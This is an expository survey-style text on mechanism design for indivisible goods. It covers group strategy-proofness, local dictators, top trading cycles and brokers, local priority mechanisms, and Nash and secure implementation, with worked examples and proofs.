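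A mechanism for two agents is group strategy-proof if it is strategy-proof and no other attainable pair of objects would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Root and Ahn describe all such mechanisms. Each agent names her first choice. If the two choices are compatible, both agents get them. Otherwise, one agent gets her first choice and the other compromises by taking her favourite among the objects compatible with it. Root and Ahn call the agent who gets her first choice the *local dictator* for that pair of choices. Who she is depends only on the two first choices, not on the rest of the agents' rankings.

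A designer cannot assign the local dictators freely. In the earlier example, an economics department and a business school cannot both hire a senior candidate. Suppose a and b are senior and c and d are junior. With the department's choice listed first, the incompatible pairs are (a, a), (a, b), (b, a), (b, b), (c, c) and (d, d).

Suppose the school were the local dictator at (b, b) and the department at (a, b). If the department ranks b, a, c, d and the school's first choice is b, truthful reports give b to the school and c to the department. If the department names a first instead, it becomes the local dictator and gets a, which it prefers to c. In general, two incompatible pairs in which one agent makes the same choice must have the same local dictator. Otherwise, the other agent can sometimes avoid a compromise by naming her second choice first.

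This condition is also sufficient. Suppose an agent has to compromise because her first choice conflicts with the other agent's first choice, $y$. If she names another object that conflicts with $y$, the local dictator is the same, so she must still compromise. If she names an object that is compatible with $y$, she gets it. Either way, she gets an object compatible with $y$, and an honest report already gives her the best such object. An agent who does not have to compromise gets her favourite object, so she has no reason to lie.

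Incompatible pairs are therefore linked whenever they share one agent's choice, and all pairs connected by a chain of links must have the same local dictator. In the hiring example, the four pairs of senior candidates form one group, while (c, c) and (d, d) each form their own. The same employer must have first claim on both senior candidates, but either employer can have first claim on c, and either can have first claim on d. Choosing one employer for each of the three groups gives $2^3 = 8$ mechanisms. The table shows the number of mechanisms for different problems with two agents and four objects.

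| Problem | Incompatible pairs of first choices | Linked groups | Group strategy-proof and efficient mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must get the same object (voting) | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| At most one senior hire, no shared hires | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Different objects (house allocation) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Up to two objects each, no sharing | 58 | 1 | 2 |

In house allocation, no two conflicts share a choice, so each object can have its own local dictator, who in effect owns it. In voting and in the allocation of bundles, all incompatible pairs belong to the same group, so the same agent always gets her first choice.

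With more than two agents, a mechanism is group strategy-proof and efficient exactly when it can produce every feasible allocation and all its marginal mechanisms have this form. This test is less informative than the one for two agents, because the objects that a pair can obtain depend on the other agents' reports and on the mechanism itself. It is still a powerful way to prove that a problem allows few mechanisms.

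### Sequential dictatorship

A *sequential dictatorship* passes the test in every problem. A designated agent picks first, and who picks next may depend on which objects the earlier agents have taken. Each agent takes her favourite object among those still compatible with the earlier choices. Serial dictatorship is the special case in which the order is fixed.

The mechanism is strategy-proof for the same reason as serial dictatorship. It is also non-bossy, because the later order depends on the object an agent takes and not on how she ranked the others, so it is group strategy-proof. Any feasible allocation results when all agents rank their objects in it first, so the mechanism is also efficient.

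Root and Ahn show that other mechanisms also exist if, for some two agents, the incompatible pairs of objects form at least two unlinked groups. Different agents can then be local dictators in different groups, and the remaining agents can pick in order. House allocation meets this condition if there are at least two objects, and school choice meets it if two schools together have no more seats than there are students. Two-sided matching, in which each agent on one side must have a partner on the other, meets it if each side has at least two agents. For school choice and two-sided matching, Root and Ahn knew of no concise description of all the group strategy-proof and efficient mechanisms.

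Roommate matching, unlike two-sided matching, leaves no alternative to sequential dictatorship. With four students, there are three ways to form two pairs, and one student's roommate determines the other pair. Each student therefore ranks the three outcomes strictly, as voters rank three candidates. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategy-proof rule that can produce all three outcomes must be a dictatorship. A two-sided market with two agents on each side has only two possible matchings, so the four agents could instead decide by majority vote, with ties going to a fixed matching.

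Root and Ahn use induction to extend the result on roommates to any even number of students. The hardest part is ruling out marginal mechanisms in which two students become roommates only if both want to, or whenever at least one of them does. The result implies, as Takamiya had already shown in 2013, that no group strategy-proof and efficient mechanism guarantees that two students who rank each other first will share a room. The student who picks first can split the pair by choosing one of them.

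The result for bundles is equally restrictive. If each agent can receive up to $k$ objects, with $k \ge 2$, and may have any strict ranking of bundles, the only group strategy-proof and efficient mechanisms are sequential dictatorships. An example with two objects shows the difficulty. Suppose agent 1 has first claim on a, agent 2 has first claim on b, and agent 1 gets both objects when both agents want the bundle of a and b. Agent 1's true first choice is b alone and her second is the bundle, while agent 2's true first choice is also b alone.

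If agent 1 is honest, agent 2 gets b. Suppose agent 1 instead claims to want both objects. Someone must then prevail in the conflict between her claim to both and agent 2's claim to b:

- If agent 1 prevails, she gets both objects, which is her second choice, so she has gained by lying.
- If agent 2 prevails, consider a profile in which agent 1 truly wants both objects and agent 2 also wants both, with b alone as her second choice. Honesty lets agent 1 take both, but agent 2 can get b by claiming to want only that.

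One agent must therefore have first claim on everything. Pápai proved a version of this theorem in 2001 for agents who can receive any number of objects, and John Hatfield proved one in 2009 for agents who must each receive exactly $k$.

Similar limits apply when objects come in categories. *Allocating Indivisible Items in Categorized Domains* (Mackin and Xia, 2015) gives the example of a seminar in which ten students must each receive one of ten topics and one of ten dates. A student's favourite date may depend on her topic, so she can have any strict ranking of the hundred combinations. A mechanism is category-wise neutral if renaming the items within a category changes only the names in the outcome. Mackin and Xia prove that with two or more categories, the only strategy-proof, non-bossy and category-wise neutral mechanisms are serial dictatorships.

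Efficiency follows from the other conditions, so it does not need to be assumed. Renaming topics and dates can turn any allocation into any other, so a category-wise neutral mechanism can produce every allocation. A group strategy-proof mechanism that can do this is efficient. Category-wise neutrality also explains why the order of choice is fixed, because the next picker cannot depend on the name of the topic that the previous student took. Mackin and Xia's condition is weaker than ordinary neutrality, which also applies to renamings that mix up whole bundles.

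These results do not cover the version of top trading cycles in which agents can trade only their whole endowments, because that version cannot produce every allocation.

The theorem on local dictators extends most directly to problems in which any one agent can always resolve a conflict. Suppose a manager must assign every task to at least one worker, and each worker names her favourite set of tasks. If these sets leave some tasks uncovered, one worker must accept her favourite set among those that include all the missing tasks. Root and Ahn prove that every group strategy-proof and efficient mechanism for such problems works this way. Which worker must adjust can depend on the others' requests but not on her own, because otherwise she could avoid the extra work by changing her request.

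### Top trading cycles

As shown earlier, every cycle in top trading cycles survives a monotonic transformation. The mechanism is therefore Maskin monotonic, and by the equivalence theorem no coalition can manipulate it.

The argument extends to mechanisms in which agents bring no objects of their own. In Pápai's hierarchical exchange, each object has an owner at every stage. An owner keeps her objects until she leaves, and any she leaves behind pass to remaining agents by rules set in advance. After a monotonic transformation, one can clear the same cycles in the same order as before. At each step, the same agents have left with the same objects, so the remaining objects have the same owners and the next cycle forms again. The order of clearing does not affect the outcome, as Pycia and Ünver note, so the allocation stays the same.

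Bird's 1984 proof follows the cycles directly, and Sandholtz and Tai trace its error to a claim about the agents who leave in the early cycles. Bird assumed that if these agents change their rankings but all still place their assigned objects above every object from later cycles, the same agents will leave in the early cycles. The counterexample described earlier refutes this, because agent 2 promotes an object from her own cycle and agent 3 stays behind. Maskin monotonicity avoids this problem because it concerns only rankings in which no object from any cycle overtakes the assigned one.

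Bird also presented the strong form of the result as an immediate corollary, arguing that an agent who lies to help another must end up with an object she likes less. Sandholtz and Tai point out that this is not immediate, since other members of the coalition may have lied too. They fill the gap with a lemma about moving assigned objects to the top of the rankings, which is a special case of Maskin monotonicity.

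Hervé Moulin in 1995 and Pápai in 2000 had already given other proofs of the theorem, so it was already known to be true. Authors disagree on who proved it first. Pycia and Ünver credit Roth's 1982 paper. Takamiya, like Sandholtz and Tai, credits Roth only with individual strategy-proofness and Bird with the result on coalitions.

### The only mechanism for a housing market

Top trading cycles is *individually rational*, meaning no agent receives an object she ranks below the one she owns. Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that it is the only mechanism for a housing market that is strategy-proof, individually rational and Pareto efficient. Tayfun Sönmez showed in 1996 that it is also the only one when Maskin monotonicity replaces strategy-proofness.

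Takamiya weakened the efficiency condition in Sönmez's result, requiring only that the mechanism can produce every allocation. A Maskin monotonic mechanism is group strategy-proof, so if it can produce every allocation, it is also efficient, and Ma's theorem applies.

Maskin monotonicity also allows a direct proof. Let $S$ be a cycle that forms in the first round of top trading cycles at an arbitrary profile, and let $x_i$ be what each member $i$ would receive in it.

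1. Let each member of $S$ rank $x_i$ first and her own object second. By individual rationality, she receives one of these two objects.
2. If one member keeps her own object, the member who wants that object must keep hers too, and so on around the cycle. All of them would then prefer to trade, and their trade would not affect anyone else. This contradicts efficiency, so every member gets $x_i$.
3. Now restore the members' true rankings. Each of them truly ranks $x_i$ first, so this is a monotonic transformation and the allocation does not change.

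The first cycle therefore trades under any such mechanism. The same argument works for each later cycle. Any object that a member of the cycle prefers to $x_i$ has already gone to someone in an earlier cycle, whatever she reports. If she moves her own object directly below $x_i$, she again receives either $x_i$ or her own object. Restoring her true ranking is a monotonic transformation because the same objects are above $x_i$ in both rankings. The mechanism thus agrees with top trading cycles at every profile.

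Takamiya shows that none of the three conditions is redundant. A mechanism that leaves everyone with their own object is Maskin monotonic and individually rational, but it never produces any other allocation. Serial dictatorship is Maskin monotonic and can produce every allocation, but it may take away an agent's object.

Without Maskin monotonicity, the result fails even for strategy-proof mechanisms. Suppose agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 own a, b, c and d. The mechanism runs top trading cycles, with one exception. If agent 1 ranks b, a, c, d, agent 2 ranks a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 each prefer the other's object to their own, then agents 1 and 2 swap but agents 3 and 4 do not. Neither agent 3 nor agent 4 can gain by lying, because the only way for one of them to avoid the exception is to claim to prefer her own object, and then she keeps it. The mechanism is strategy-proof and individually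 rational, and it can produce every allocation. But it is inefficient, because agents 3 and 4 would both gain by swapping. It is also bossy, because agent 1 can make them swap by reversing c and d in her ranking, and she gets b either way.

### Owners and brokers

When nobody owns anything at the outset, many more mechanisms are group strategy-proof and efficient. Pycia and Ünver found the complete class, which they call *trading cycles*. It extends hierarchical exchange, which for some time seemed close to a complete description, although Pápai herself gave an example of a mechanism outside it. The extension adds brokers to the owners of hierarchical exchange. An *owner* can keep or trade her object, while a *broker* can trade hers but cannot take it for herself as long as other agents could still want it.

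In their simplest example, agents 1, 2 and 3 control a, b and c respectively. The procedure is top trading cycles, except that agent 1 is a broker, who must point to her favourite object other than a while anyone else remains. Suppose agents 2 and 3 both prefer a to b and b to c.

| Agent 1's report | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | b | a | c |
| a, c, b | c | b | a |

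If agent 1 reports a, b, c, she points to b while agent 2 points to a, so they swap and agent 2 gets a. If she reports a, c, b, she swaps with agent 3, who gets a instead. This cannot happen under hierarchical exchange, because a has an initial owner who takes it whenever everyone ranks it first.

The second choice of the broker, agent 1, thus decides who gets the object that all three want. This is not bossiness, because her own object also changes, from b to c. In terms of marginal mechanisms, agents 2 and 3 conflict over a, and agent 1's report determines which of them is the local dictator.

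The mechanism is efficient because the broker misses her first choice only if it goes to someone else who wants it. This would fail with two brokers. If agent 1 brokered a, agent 2 brokered b, and each ranked the object she controlled first and the other's second, they would have to swap, although both would prefer not to. There can therefore be at most one broker at a time, and she controls no other object.

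Further conditions govern what happens to control rights after some agents have left. For instance, an agent who owns an object keeps owning it while both remain, and if an agent leaves with an object that someone else controlled, that controller takes over whatever the departing agent owned. These rules ensure that, as under top trading cycles, the set of objects an agent can obtain never shrinks from one round to the next. Pycia and Ünver prove that trading cycles are group strategy-proof by showing separately that they are strategy-proof and non-bossy. Brokers make non-bossiness harder to prove, because a broker can lose her role during the procedure.

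The more surprising half of the theorem is that no other mechanisms are group strategy-proof and efficient. Pycia and Ünver identify who controls an object from the outcomes alone. They look at all the profiles in which every agent ranks the object $h$ first. If the same agent gets $h$ at all of them, she is its owner. If not, exactly one agent gets her second choice at all of them, and she is the broker. They regard the proof that one of these two cases must hold as the hardest part of the paper. Repeating this procedure after some agents have left recovers the control rights at every stage.

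Several earlier theorems follow. A serial dictatorship is the case in which one agent at a time owns all the remaining objects. Svensson's result that only serial dictatorships are group strategy-proof and neutral follows because neutrality prevents control rights from depending on the names of the objects. If some agents own objects from the outset, the mechanisms that are group strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational are the trading cycles in which those agents control their own objects and none of them is a broker.

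Brokers can make the outcome fairer. Pycia and Ünver give an example in which a mechanism with one broker distributes welfare more equally than any hierarchical exchange does, as measured by Lorenz dominance, a criterion economists use to compare income distributions.

### Building mechanisms for other problems

Trading cycles apply only when agents need different objects. For many other restrictions on feasible assignments, designers have had no general method except letting agents pick in order. *Local Priority Mechanisms*, also by Root and Ahn, gives a method for any restriction. The designer specifies a set of *local compromisers* for every infeasible assignment. The procedure starts by assigning every agent her first choice. While the assignment is infeasible, each of its local compromisers moves to the next object on her list. The designer must choose the compromisers so that nobody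 runs out of objects before the assignment becomes feasible.

Under the broker mechanism, for example, agent 1 is the local compromiser when all three agents want a. If everyone ranks a, b, c, the procedure passes through these assignments, written in the order of the agents:

$$(a,a,a) \to (b,a,a) \to (b,a,b) \to (b,a,c)$$

Agent 1 compromises at the first step and agent 3 at the other two, and the result is the same as in the table above. Top trading cycles, serial dictatorship and deferred acceptance for school choice also fit this description. In deferred acceptance, the compromisers are the students whom an oversubscribed school would reject. At the profile used earlier to show that deferred acceptance is bossy, the procedure goes from $(b,a,a)$ through $(b,b,a)$ and $(a,b,a)$ to $(a,b,c)$, matching the schools' rejections step by step.

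Three properties together characterise local priority mechanisms:

- *Unanimity.* If the agents' first choices are compatible, everyone gets her first choice.
- *Fixed compromiser.* For every incompatible list of first choices, there is at least one agent who never gets hers, however the agents rank their other objects.
- *Compromiser invariance.* If all such agents move their first choices to the bottom of their lists, the outcome does not change.

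Maskin monotonicity implies compromiser invariance, since each of these agents only lowers an object that she did not receive. Immediate acceptance violates compromiser invariance. In the earlier example, student 2 never gets object a when student 1 also ranks it first, yet she gets b instead of c if she moves a to the bottom of her list. Deferred acceptance for two-sided matching, where both sides report preferences, is not a local priority mechanism either.

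Groups can manipulate some local priority mechanisms, such as deferred acceptance. *Local Priority Mechanisms* gives conditions on the paths through infeasible assignments that are sufficient for group strategy-proofness. It also shows that a mechanism is both a local priority mechanism and group strategy-proof if and only if it satisfies unanimity, fixed compromiser and Maskin monotonicity. Local priority mechanisms are most useful for restrictions that no familiar mechanism fits, such as a house that can go either to one agent or to all of them. Root and Ahn see no obvious way to adapt top trading cycles to that problem, but a designer can still specify who must compromise at each infeasible assignment.

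## What the equivalence means for implementation

Maskin devised his condition to study games in which agents may say whatever suits them. A designer knows which allocation she wants at each profile of rankings, but she does not know the profile. She can set up a game and hope that the agents' own interests lead them to the allocation she wants. A game consists of a set of messages for each agent and a function that turns every combination of messages into an allocation. A message may be the agent's own ranking, a number, or a claim about other agents' rankings.

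In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent can do better by changing her own message while the others keep theirs. A game *Nash-implements* a mechanism if, at every profile, it has at least one Nash equilibrium and all its Nash equilibria give the allocation the mechanism chooses.

Strategy-proofness differs from Nash implementation in two ways. First, it lets agents report honestly without knowing each other's rankings. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent responds to what the others actually do, so the theory usually assumes that the agents know each other's rankings and only the designer does not. Second, a strategy-proof mechanism can have equilibria besides the honest one that lead to bad outcomes, which Nash implementation rules out.

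This second requirement is harder to meet. Maskin and Sjöström point out that a designer facing three or more informed agents could ask each of them to report the whole preference profile and ignore a single dissenter. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, because no agent can change the outcome alone. But for the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for all the agents to report the same false profile.

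### Why an implementable mechanism is Maskin monotonic

Suppose that a game implements $f$ and that $f(R) = x$. At $R$, the game then has an equilibrium $m$ that leads to $x$. Let $A_i(m)$ be the set of allocations that agent $i$ can reach by changing only her own message. Since $m$ is an equilibrium, she finds none of them better than $x$. If $R'$ is a monotonic transformation of $R$ at $x$, then

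$$A_i(m) \subseteq L(x, R_i) \subseteq L(x, R'_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

So no agent can gain by changing her message at $R'$ either, and $m$ is still an equilibrium. Since $m$ leads to $x$ and every equilibrium at $R'$ must lead to $f(R')$, we have $f(R') = x$.

Because Nash implementation requires Maskin monotonicity, the equivalence theorem means that a designer can Nash-implement an allocation mechanism only if it is group strategy-proof. When agents may have any strict ranking of single objects, Nash implementation therefore allows fewer mechanisms than strategy-proofness does, even though Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement on agents' incentives.

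Deferred acceptance, for example, is strategy-proof, but if the schools' priorities contain one of Ergin's cycles, it is not Maskin monotonic, so no game implements it in Nash equilibrium.

### Maskin's game

Maskin also proved a partial converse, that with three or more agents, a designer can Nash-implement every Maskin monotonic rule that satisfies *no veto power*. A rule satisfies this condition if it chooses every outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first.

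The proof constructs a game in which each agent announces a profile of everybody's rankings, requests an outcome and names a whole number from 1 to $n$, the number of agents. This version is slightly simpler than Maskin and Sjöström's and is for rules with a single outcome.

1. If all agents announce the same profile $R$, the outcome is $f(R)$.
2. If all agents except one announce $R$, the dissenter gets the outcome she requests, provided that she finds it no better than $f(R)$ according to the ranking that $R$ gives her. Otherwise the outcome is $f(R)$.
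3. In all other cases, the sum of the numbers picks out one agent, as in a children's counting game, and she gets the outcome she requests.

If everybody announces the true profile, a dissenter can obtain only outcomes that she truly finds no better. Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium.

Now suppose that everybody announces a false profile $R$ in equilibrium. Each agent could have dissented and requested anything in her lower contour set under $R$. Since she does not want to, she truly finds none of these outcomes better than $f(R)$. The true profile is therefore a monotonic transformation of $R$ at $f(R)$, and by Maskin monotonicity the mechanism chooses the same outcome at both profiles.

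If the agents disagree, everyone except perhaps a lone dissenter can get their favourite outcome by announcing a profile that nobody else has announced and naming a winning number. In an equilibrium, the outcome must therefore already be the favourite of all these agents, so the rule chooses it by no veto power.

Three agents are necessary because, with only two, the designer cannot tell which one is the dissenter when they contradict each other. The game is a device for a proof, and Maskin and Sjöström recommend looking for much simpler games in applications.

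### Why allocation mechanisms violate no veto power

No veto power is a mild condition when people divide goods they always want more of, because each person's favourite outcome is to get everything, so no two people share a favourite. It is more demanding when each agent cares about only one object, because she is equally happy with every allocation that gives it to her, and one allocation can easily be a favourite of all agents but one.

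Top trading cycles violates no veto power. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c. Agent 1 ranks c first, agent 2 ranks b first, and agent 3 prefers c to a. The allocation (c, b, a) gives agents 1 and 2 their first choices, so no veto power requires the mechanism to choose it. Top trading cycles instead lets agent 3 keep c and leaves agent 1 with a, so agent 3's right to keep her own object is a veto.

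No mechanism that returns one allocation at every profile satisfies the no-veto-power condition. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both rank b first, and the other agents' favourites differ from b and from one another. One allocation gives everybody except agent 2 her favourite, and another gives everybody except agent 1 hers. The condition requires the mechanism to choose both.

Maskin's theorem therefore never applies directly to these mechanisms. Neither does a variant by Mizukami and Wakayama, which replaces Maskin monotonicity with non-bossiness and individual monotonicity, which are easier to check, but keeps the no-veto-power condition. The variant is more useful for exchanging divisible goods, where no veto power usually holds automatically.

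### Implementing top trading cycles without it

Top trading cycles is nevertheless Nash implementable when there are at least three agents. Fujinaka and Wakayama (2008), in *Secure implementation in Shapley-Scarf housing markets*, credit Sönmez with proving this in 1996. We can see why it holds by finding where Maskin's game fails and repairing it.

Suppose agents 2 and 3 announce a profile at which agent 1 ranks c, b, a, agent 2 ranks a first and agent 3 ranks c first. Top trading cycles would then give (b, a, c). Agent 1 may dissent and request any allocation that gives her a or b, including (b, c, a). Now suppose agent 1's true ranking is the announced one, but agent 2 actually most wants c and agent 3 most wants a. It is an equilibrium for agent 1 to request (b, c, a), because agents 2 and 3 get their favourites and agent 1 cannot get c. But at the true profile, agents 1 and 3 would swap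 under top trading cycles.

Maskin and Sjöström call such a request an awkward outcome for the dissenter, and the general remedy is to forbid it. With fewer permitted requests, a dissenter has a harder time exposing a false consensus, so the rule must usually satisfy a condition stronger than Maskin monotonicity.

An agent in a housing market loses nothing from the shorter list of allocations, because she cares only about which object she gets. Each agent can request an object instead of an allocation. If the game grants her request, she swaps with the object's owner and everyone else keeps their own object. Agent 1 can still obtain b, but only through the allocation (b, a, c).

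Suppose that in equilibrium a dissenter has obtained an object in this way. All other agents must have their favourites, so the object's original owner most wants the dissenter's original object, and everybody else most wants to keep her own. The dissenter likes her new object at least as much as her old one, which was also on her list because top trading cycles never gives anyone an object she likes less than her own. Top trading cycles therefore makes the same swap at these rankings. In the remaining cases, either everybody has her favourite, which top trading cycles also gives her, or the earlier argument from Maskin monotonicity applies.

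Fujinaka and Wakayama prove that no game works with two agents. Suppose agent 1 owns a and agent 2 owns b. When both want b, agent 2 keeps it, so she must have a message that prevents agent 1 from getting b, whatever agent 1 does. Similarly, when both want a, agent 1 must have a message that prevents agent 2 from getting a. If they send these two messages, neither can bring about a trade alone, so the messages form an equilibrium at every profile, including the one at which both want to swap.

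### Marriage markets and groups

A designer can implement more rules if she is willing to accept several outcomes at the same profile. *Nash implementation of matching rules* (Kara and Sönmez 1996) shows that in marriage markets, where both sides have preferences, a designer can implement the rule that accepts all stable matchings, even though mechanisms that always select the best stable matching for one side are bossy. Any implementable rule that is Pareto efficient and never forces an unwanted partner on anyone must accept every stable matching, so this rule is the smallest of that kind.

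Takamiya (2010), in *Maskin monotonic coalition formation rules respecting group rights*, extends the result to problems in which people divide into groups and care only about which group they belong to. He requires that a group always form if all its members rank it first. With strict preferences and at least three people, the *strict core* is the only Nash implementable rule with this property. It selects every division in which no permitted group could break away and make at least one of its members better off and none worse off.

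Takamiya replaces no veto power with *essential monotonicity*, a condition Takehiko Yamato published in 1992. When preferences change, the rule must keep its choice as long as no agent comes to prefer an "essential" outcome from her lower contour set, the outcomes she originally ranked no higher than that choice. An outcome in this set is essential if the rule chooses it at some profile where she prefers every outcome outside the set to it. Takamiya proves that for the strict core all outcomes in the lower contour set are essential, so Maskin monotonicity is enough.

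When the strict core can be empty, no rule that always returns an outcome can both be Nash implementable and form every group whose members all rank it first. For example, suppose three students are looking for a roommate and each would rather share than live alone. Student 1 prefers 2 to 3, student 2 prefers 3 to 1, and student 3 prefers 1 to 2. Whichever two share, one of them and the third student would prefer to live together, so the strict core is empty.

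### Bad equilibria of the reporting game

These results show that some game implements a mechanism. In practice, organisers normally ask agents for their rankings and apply the mechanism to those rankings. If the mechanism is group strategy-proof, truth-telling is an equilibrium of this reporting game and no coalition can gain by departing from it, but the game can have other equilibria.

Suppose two owners each want the other's house, but both report that they prefer their own. Top trading cycles leaves them where they are. If one switches to reporting truthfully, she points to the other's house, but the other owner still points to her own, and nothing changes. Neither can gain by changing her report alone, so the two false reports form a Nash equilibrium, although both owners would be better off swapping. Group strategy-proofness does not exclude this equilibrium because it only rules out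 joint misreports that benefit a coalition whose members would otherwise report honestly.

Maskin's game excludes this outcome if there is at least one more agent. Suppose everybody announces that the two owners prefer their own houses. The first owner can dissent, request the second's house, and get it, because the false profile ranks that house below her own. In the reporting game she cannot do this, because she reports only her own ranking and the second owner's report keeps the house from her.

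*Prevalence of Truthtelling and Implementation* (Bochet and Tumennasan, 2016) gives an example in which agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c, respectively. Agent 1 ranks b, a, c; agent 2 ranks a, c, b; and agent 3 ranks b first and c second. If agent 1 falsely ranks a first and agent 2 falsely ranks c first, agent 3 benefits.

| Reports | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | b | a | c |
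| Agents 1 and 2 lie | a | c | b |
| Only agent 1 lies | a | c | b |
| Only agent 2 lies | a | c | b |

Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 gains by switching alone to a truthful report, and agent 3 has her favourite, b. The allocation is also Pareto efficient. Agent 1 could gain only by taking b from agent 3, and agent 2 could gain only by taking a from agent 1, who would be worse off unless she got b in return. A designer therefore cannot rely on inefficiency to identify bad equilibria.

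Experiments suggest that people do end up in such equilibria. Bochet and Tumennasan describe a 2006 experiment by Timothy Cason and colleagues that compared two strategy-proof mechanisms. Under the mechanism with bad equilibria, subjects played their dominant strategies barely half the time and got stuck in those equilibria. They played their dominant strategies much more often under the other mechanism. People have no reason to change a false report if, given what the others report, it leaves them no worse off than the truth would.

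### Secure implementation

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, proposed requiring implementation in both dominant strategies and Nash equilibrium. A game *securely implements* a mechanism if, at every preference profile, the agents have dominant strategies that lead to the mechanism's outcome and every Nash equilibrium also leads to it. An agent then needs no knowledge of the others, and the outcome is still right if the agents settle on an equilibrium other than the truthful one.

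They prove that a mechanism is securely implementable exactly when it is strategy-proof and has the *rectangular property*. For agents with strict preferences over their own objects, this property requires that, for any true profile $R$ and any false profile $R'$,

$$f_i(R_i, R'_{-i}) = f_i(R') \ \text{ for every } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(R') = f(R).$$

The condition on the left means that no agent's own object would change if she alone switched to a truthful report. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, the truth is always a best reply, so the reports in $R'$ are best replies too and $R'$ is an equilibrium at $R$. Secure implementation therefore requires $R'$ to give the right outcome for $R$. Conversely, every equilibrium of a strategy-proof mechanism's reporting game meets the condition on the left.

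The same argument applies to any other game if each agent plays the strategy that would be dominant if her false ranking were her true one. A more elaborate game therefore doesn't help, because if any game securely implements a mechanism, the mechanism's own reporting game does too.

The rectangular property implies non-bossiness, so with strict preferences, every securely implementable allocation mechanism is group strategy-proof. The converse is false, since the two owners already violate it under top trading cycles. Fujinaka and Wakayama find that very little survives in housing markets:

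- If nobody may end up with less than her own object, the only securely implementable mechanism is the one in which nobody ever trades.
- If the mechanism does not depend on the names of the objects, only serial dictatorships remain.
- If it must be Pareto efficient, or just able to produce every allocation, only sequential dictatorships remain.

To prove the first result, suppose that everybody falsely ranks her own object first and therefore keeps it. If one agent reports truthfully instead, the others must still keep their own objects, so only hers is left for her. Since no agent changes the outcome by being the only one to report truthfully, the rectangular property implies that everybody also keeps her own object when all report truthfully.

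Every equilibrium of a sequential dictatorship gives the same allocation as honest reporting. The first agent to choose gets her favourite in any equilibrium, since nobody else's report can prevent it. The next agent to choose is therefore the same as under honest reports, and she gets her favourite among what remains. The same argument applies to each later agent.

If two agents have first claim on different objects, however, the problem of the two owners arises. With two agents and four objects, only two of the 16 group strategy-proof and efficient mechanisms are securely implementable, those in which the same agent has first claim on every object.

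Secure implementation is less restrictive in some other settings. When agents can make payments and the goods are divisible, Saijo and colleagues find securely implementable mechanisms that maximise total value without being dictatorial. When the goods are indivisible, however, Fujinaka and Wakayama showed in a separate paper that the only securely implementable mechanisms with payments are those that always return the same outcome.

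### Agents who can talk to each other

The two owners in the bad equilibrium could escape it by talking to each other. Bochet and Tumennasan argue that people often can, since parents discuss school applications and patients can discuss their preferences before submitting them. They therefore require good outcomes only from *strong Nash equilibria*, in which no coalition can change its messages in a way that helps at least one member and hurts none. A game gives *coalitional secure implementation* if, at every preference profile, every strong Nash equilibrium leads to the right outcome and at least one of these equilibria consists of dominant strategies.

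With strict preferences over single objects, a mechanism's own reporting game achieves this exactly when the mechanism is strategy-proof and non-bossy, which by the equivalence theorem is the same as being Maskin monotonic. The condition is necessary because honest reports form a strong Nash equilibrium at every profile only if the mechanism is group strategy-proof.

For the other direction, suppose the agents make false reports $R'$ that give a different allocation from their true preferences $R$. If all the liars reported truthfully, the allocation would change. Let $S$ be a smallest group of liars who would change it by switching to the truth together, and take any member $i$ of $S$.

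1. If all the other members of $S$ return to the truth, the allocation is still $f(R')$, because they form a smaller group.
2. When agent $i$ then returns as well, the allocation changes. By non-bossiness, her own object must change too.
3. By strategy-proofness, telling the truth cannot make her worse off. Preferences are strict, so she is better off.

This holds for every member of $S$, so they all strictly gain by switching together to truthful reports. The false reports are therefore not a strong Nash equilibrium. In the example with three agents, agents 1 and 2 form such a group, and agent 3 loses b when they switch.

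No member of the group has to do another a favour, and the agreement is simple because each member only has to report truthfully. Once they do, no part of the group has a reason to break the agreement, since group strategy-proofness ensures that no coalition among them can gain by lying again, whatever outsiders report.

The group may have to be large, though. Suppose each of ten owners most wants the next owner's house, with the tenth wanting the first's, and otherwise prefers their own. If all ten report that they want to stay, no one can move until all ten report truthfully. The theorem guarantees that such a group exists, but its members still have to identify one another.

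Allowing for coalitions thus restores all the trading cycles mechanisms of Pycia and Ünver, including top trading cycles. Takamiya had already obtained a similar result for top trading cycles in 2009 with strong equilibria. The Vickrey auction, which is bossy, remains excluded. Suppose bidder 1 values the object at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 6, but bidder 1 bids 0 and bidder 2 bids 12. Bidder 2 wins and pays nothing. Bidder 1 could win only by paying 12, and bidder 2 has no reason to agree to any change, so even a coalition of the two would not change this outcome.

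### What changes with indifference

When agents can be indifferent between objects, group strategy-proofness is no longer enough for coalitional secure implementation by the reporting game. Bochet and Tumennasan prove that the mechanism must also have the *group reversal property*. This property requires that whenever a false profile gives a different outcome from the true one, some coalition can change its reports, not necessarily to the truth, so that no member loses and at least one gains.

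Takamiya's earlier two-agent mechanism lacks this property. It is group strategy-proof, and it leaves both agents with their own objects if both are indifferent between the two. But if both indifferent agents claim to want a swap, they get one, and neither gains by changing their report. This equilibrium outcome differs from the one the mechanism selects for their true preferences, though neither agent is worse off.

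The failure does matter for a group strategy-proof rule that Bochet and Tumennasan construct for two agents and four outcomes, a, b, c and d. Agent 1 likes b and d best, then a, then c. Agent 2 likes a best, then c and d equally, then b.

| | Agent 2 honest | Agent 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 honest | a | b |
| Agent 1 lies | c | d |

If both agents lie, the outcome is d, one of agent 1's favourites. Agent 2 would prefer a, but that requires both agents to report truthfully, and agent 1 would be worse off. If only agent 2 reports truthfully, the outcome is c, which she likes as much as d. If only agent 1 does, the outcome is b, which is no better for her than d and worse for agent 2. The proof for strict preferences fails because agent 2's switch to the truth changes the outcome without making her better off.

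A stronger form of non-bossiness, *non-bossiness in welfare*, closes this gap. It requires that no agent can change the outcome with a report that leaves her exactly as well off. Together with strategy-proofness, it implies the group reversal property on any domain, and it implies group strategy-proofness if each agent can have, for any two of her possible assignments, a preference that ranks one first and the other second.

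Non-bossiness in welfare is very demanding if an agent may be indifferent between all objects. Such an agent is equally well off whatever she reports, so the condition requires that her report never affect the outcome. If every agent may have these preferences, only constant mechanisms satisfy the condition.
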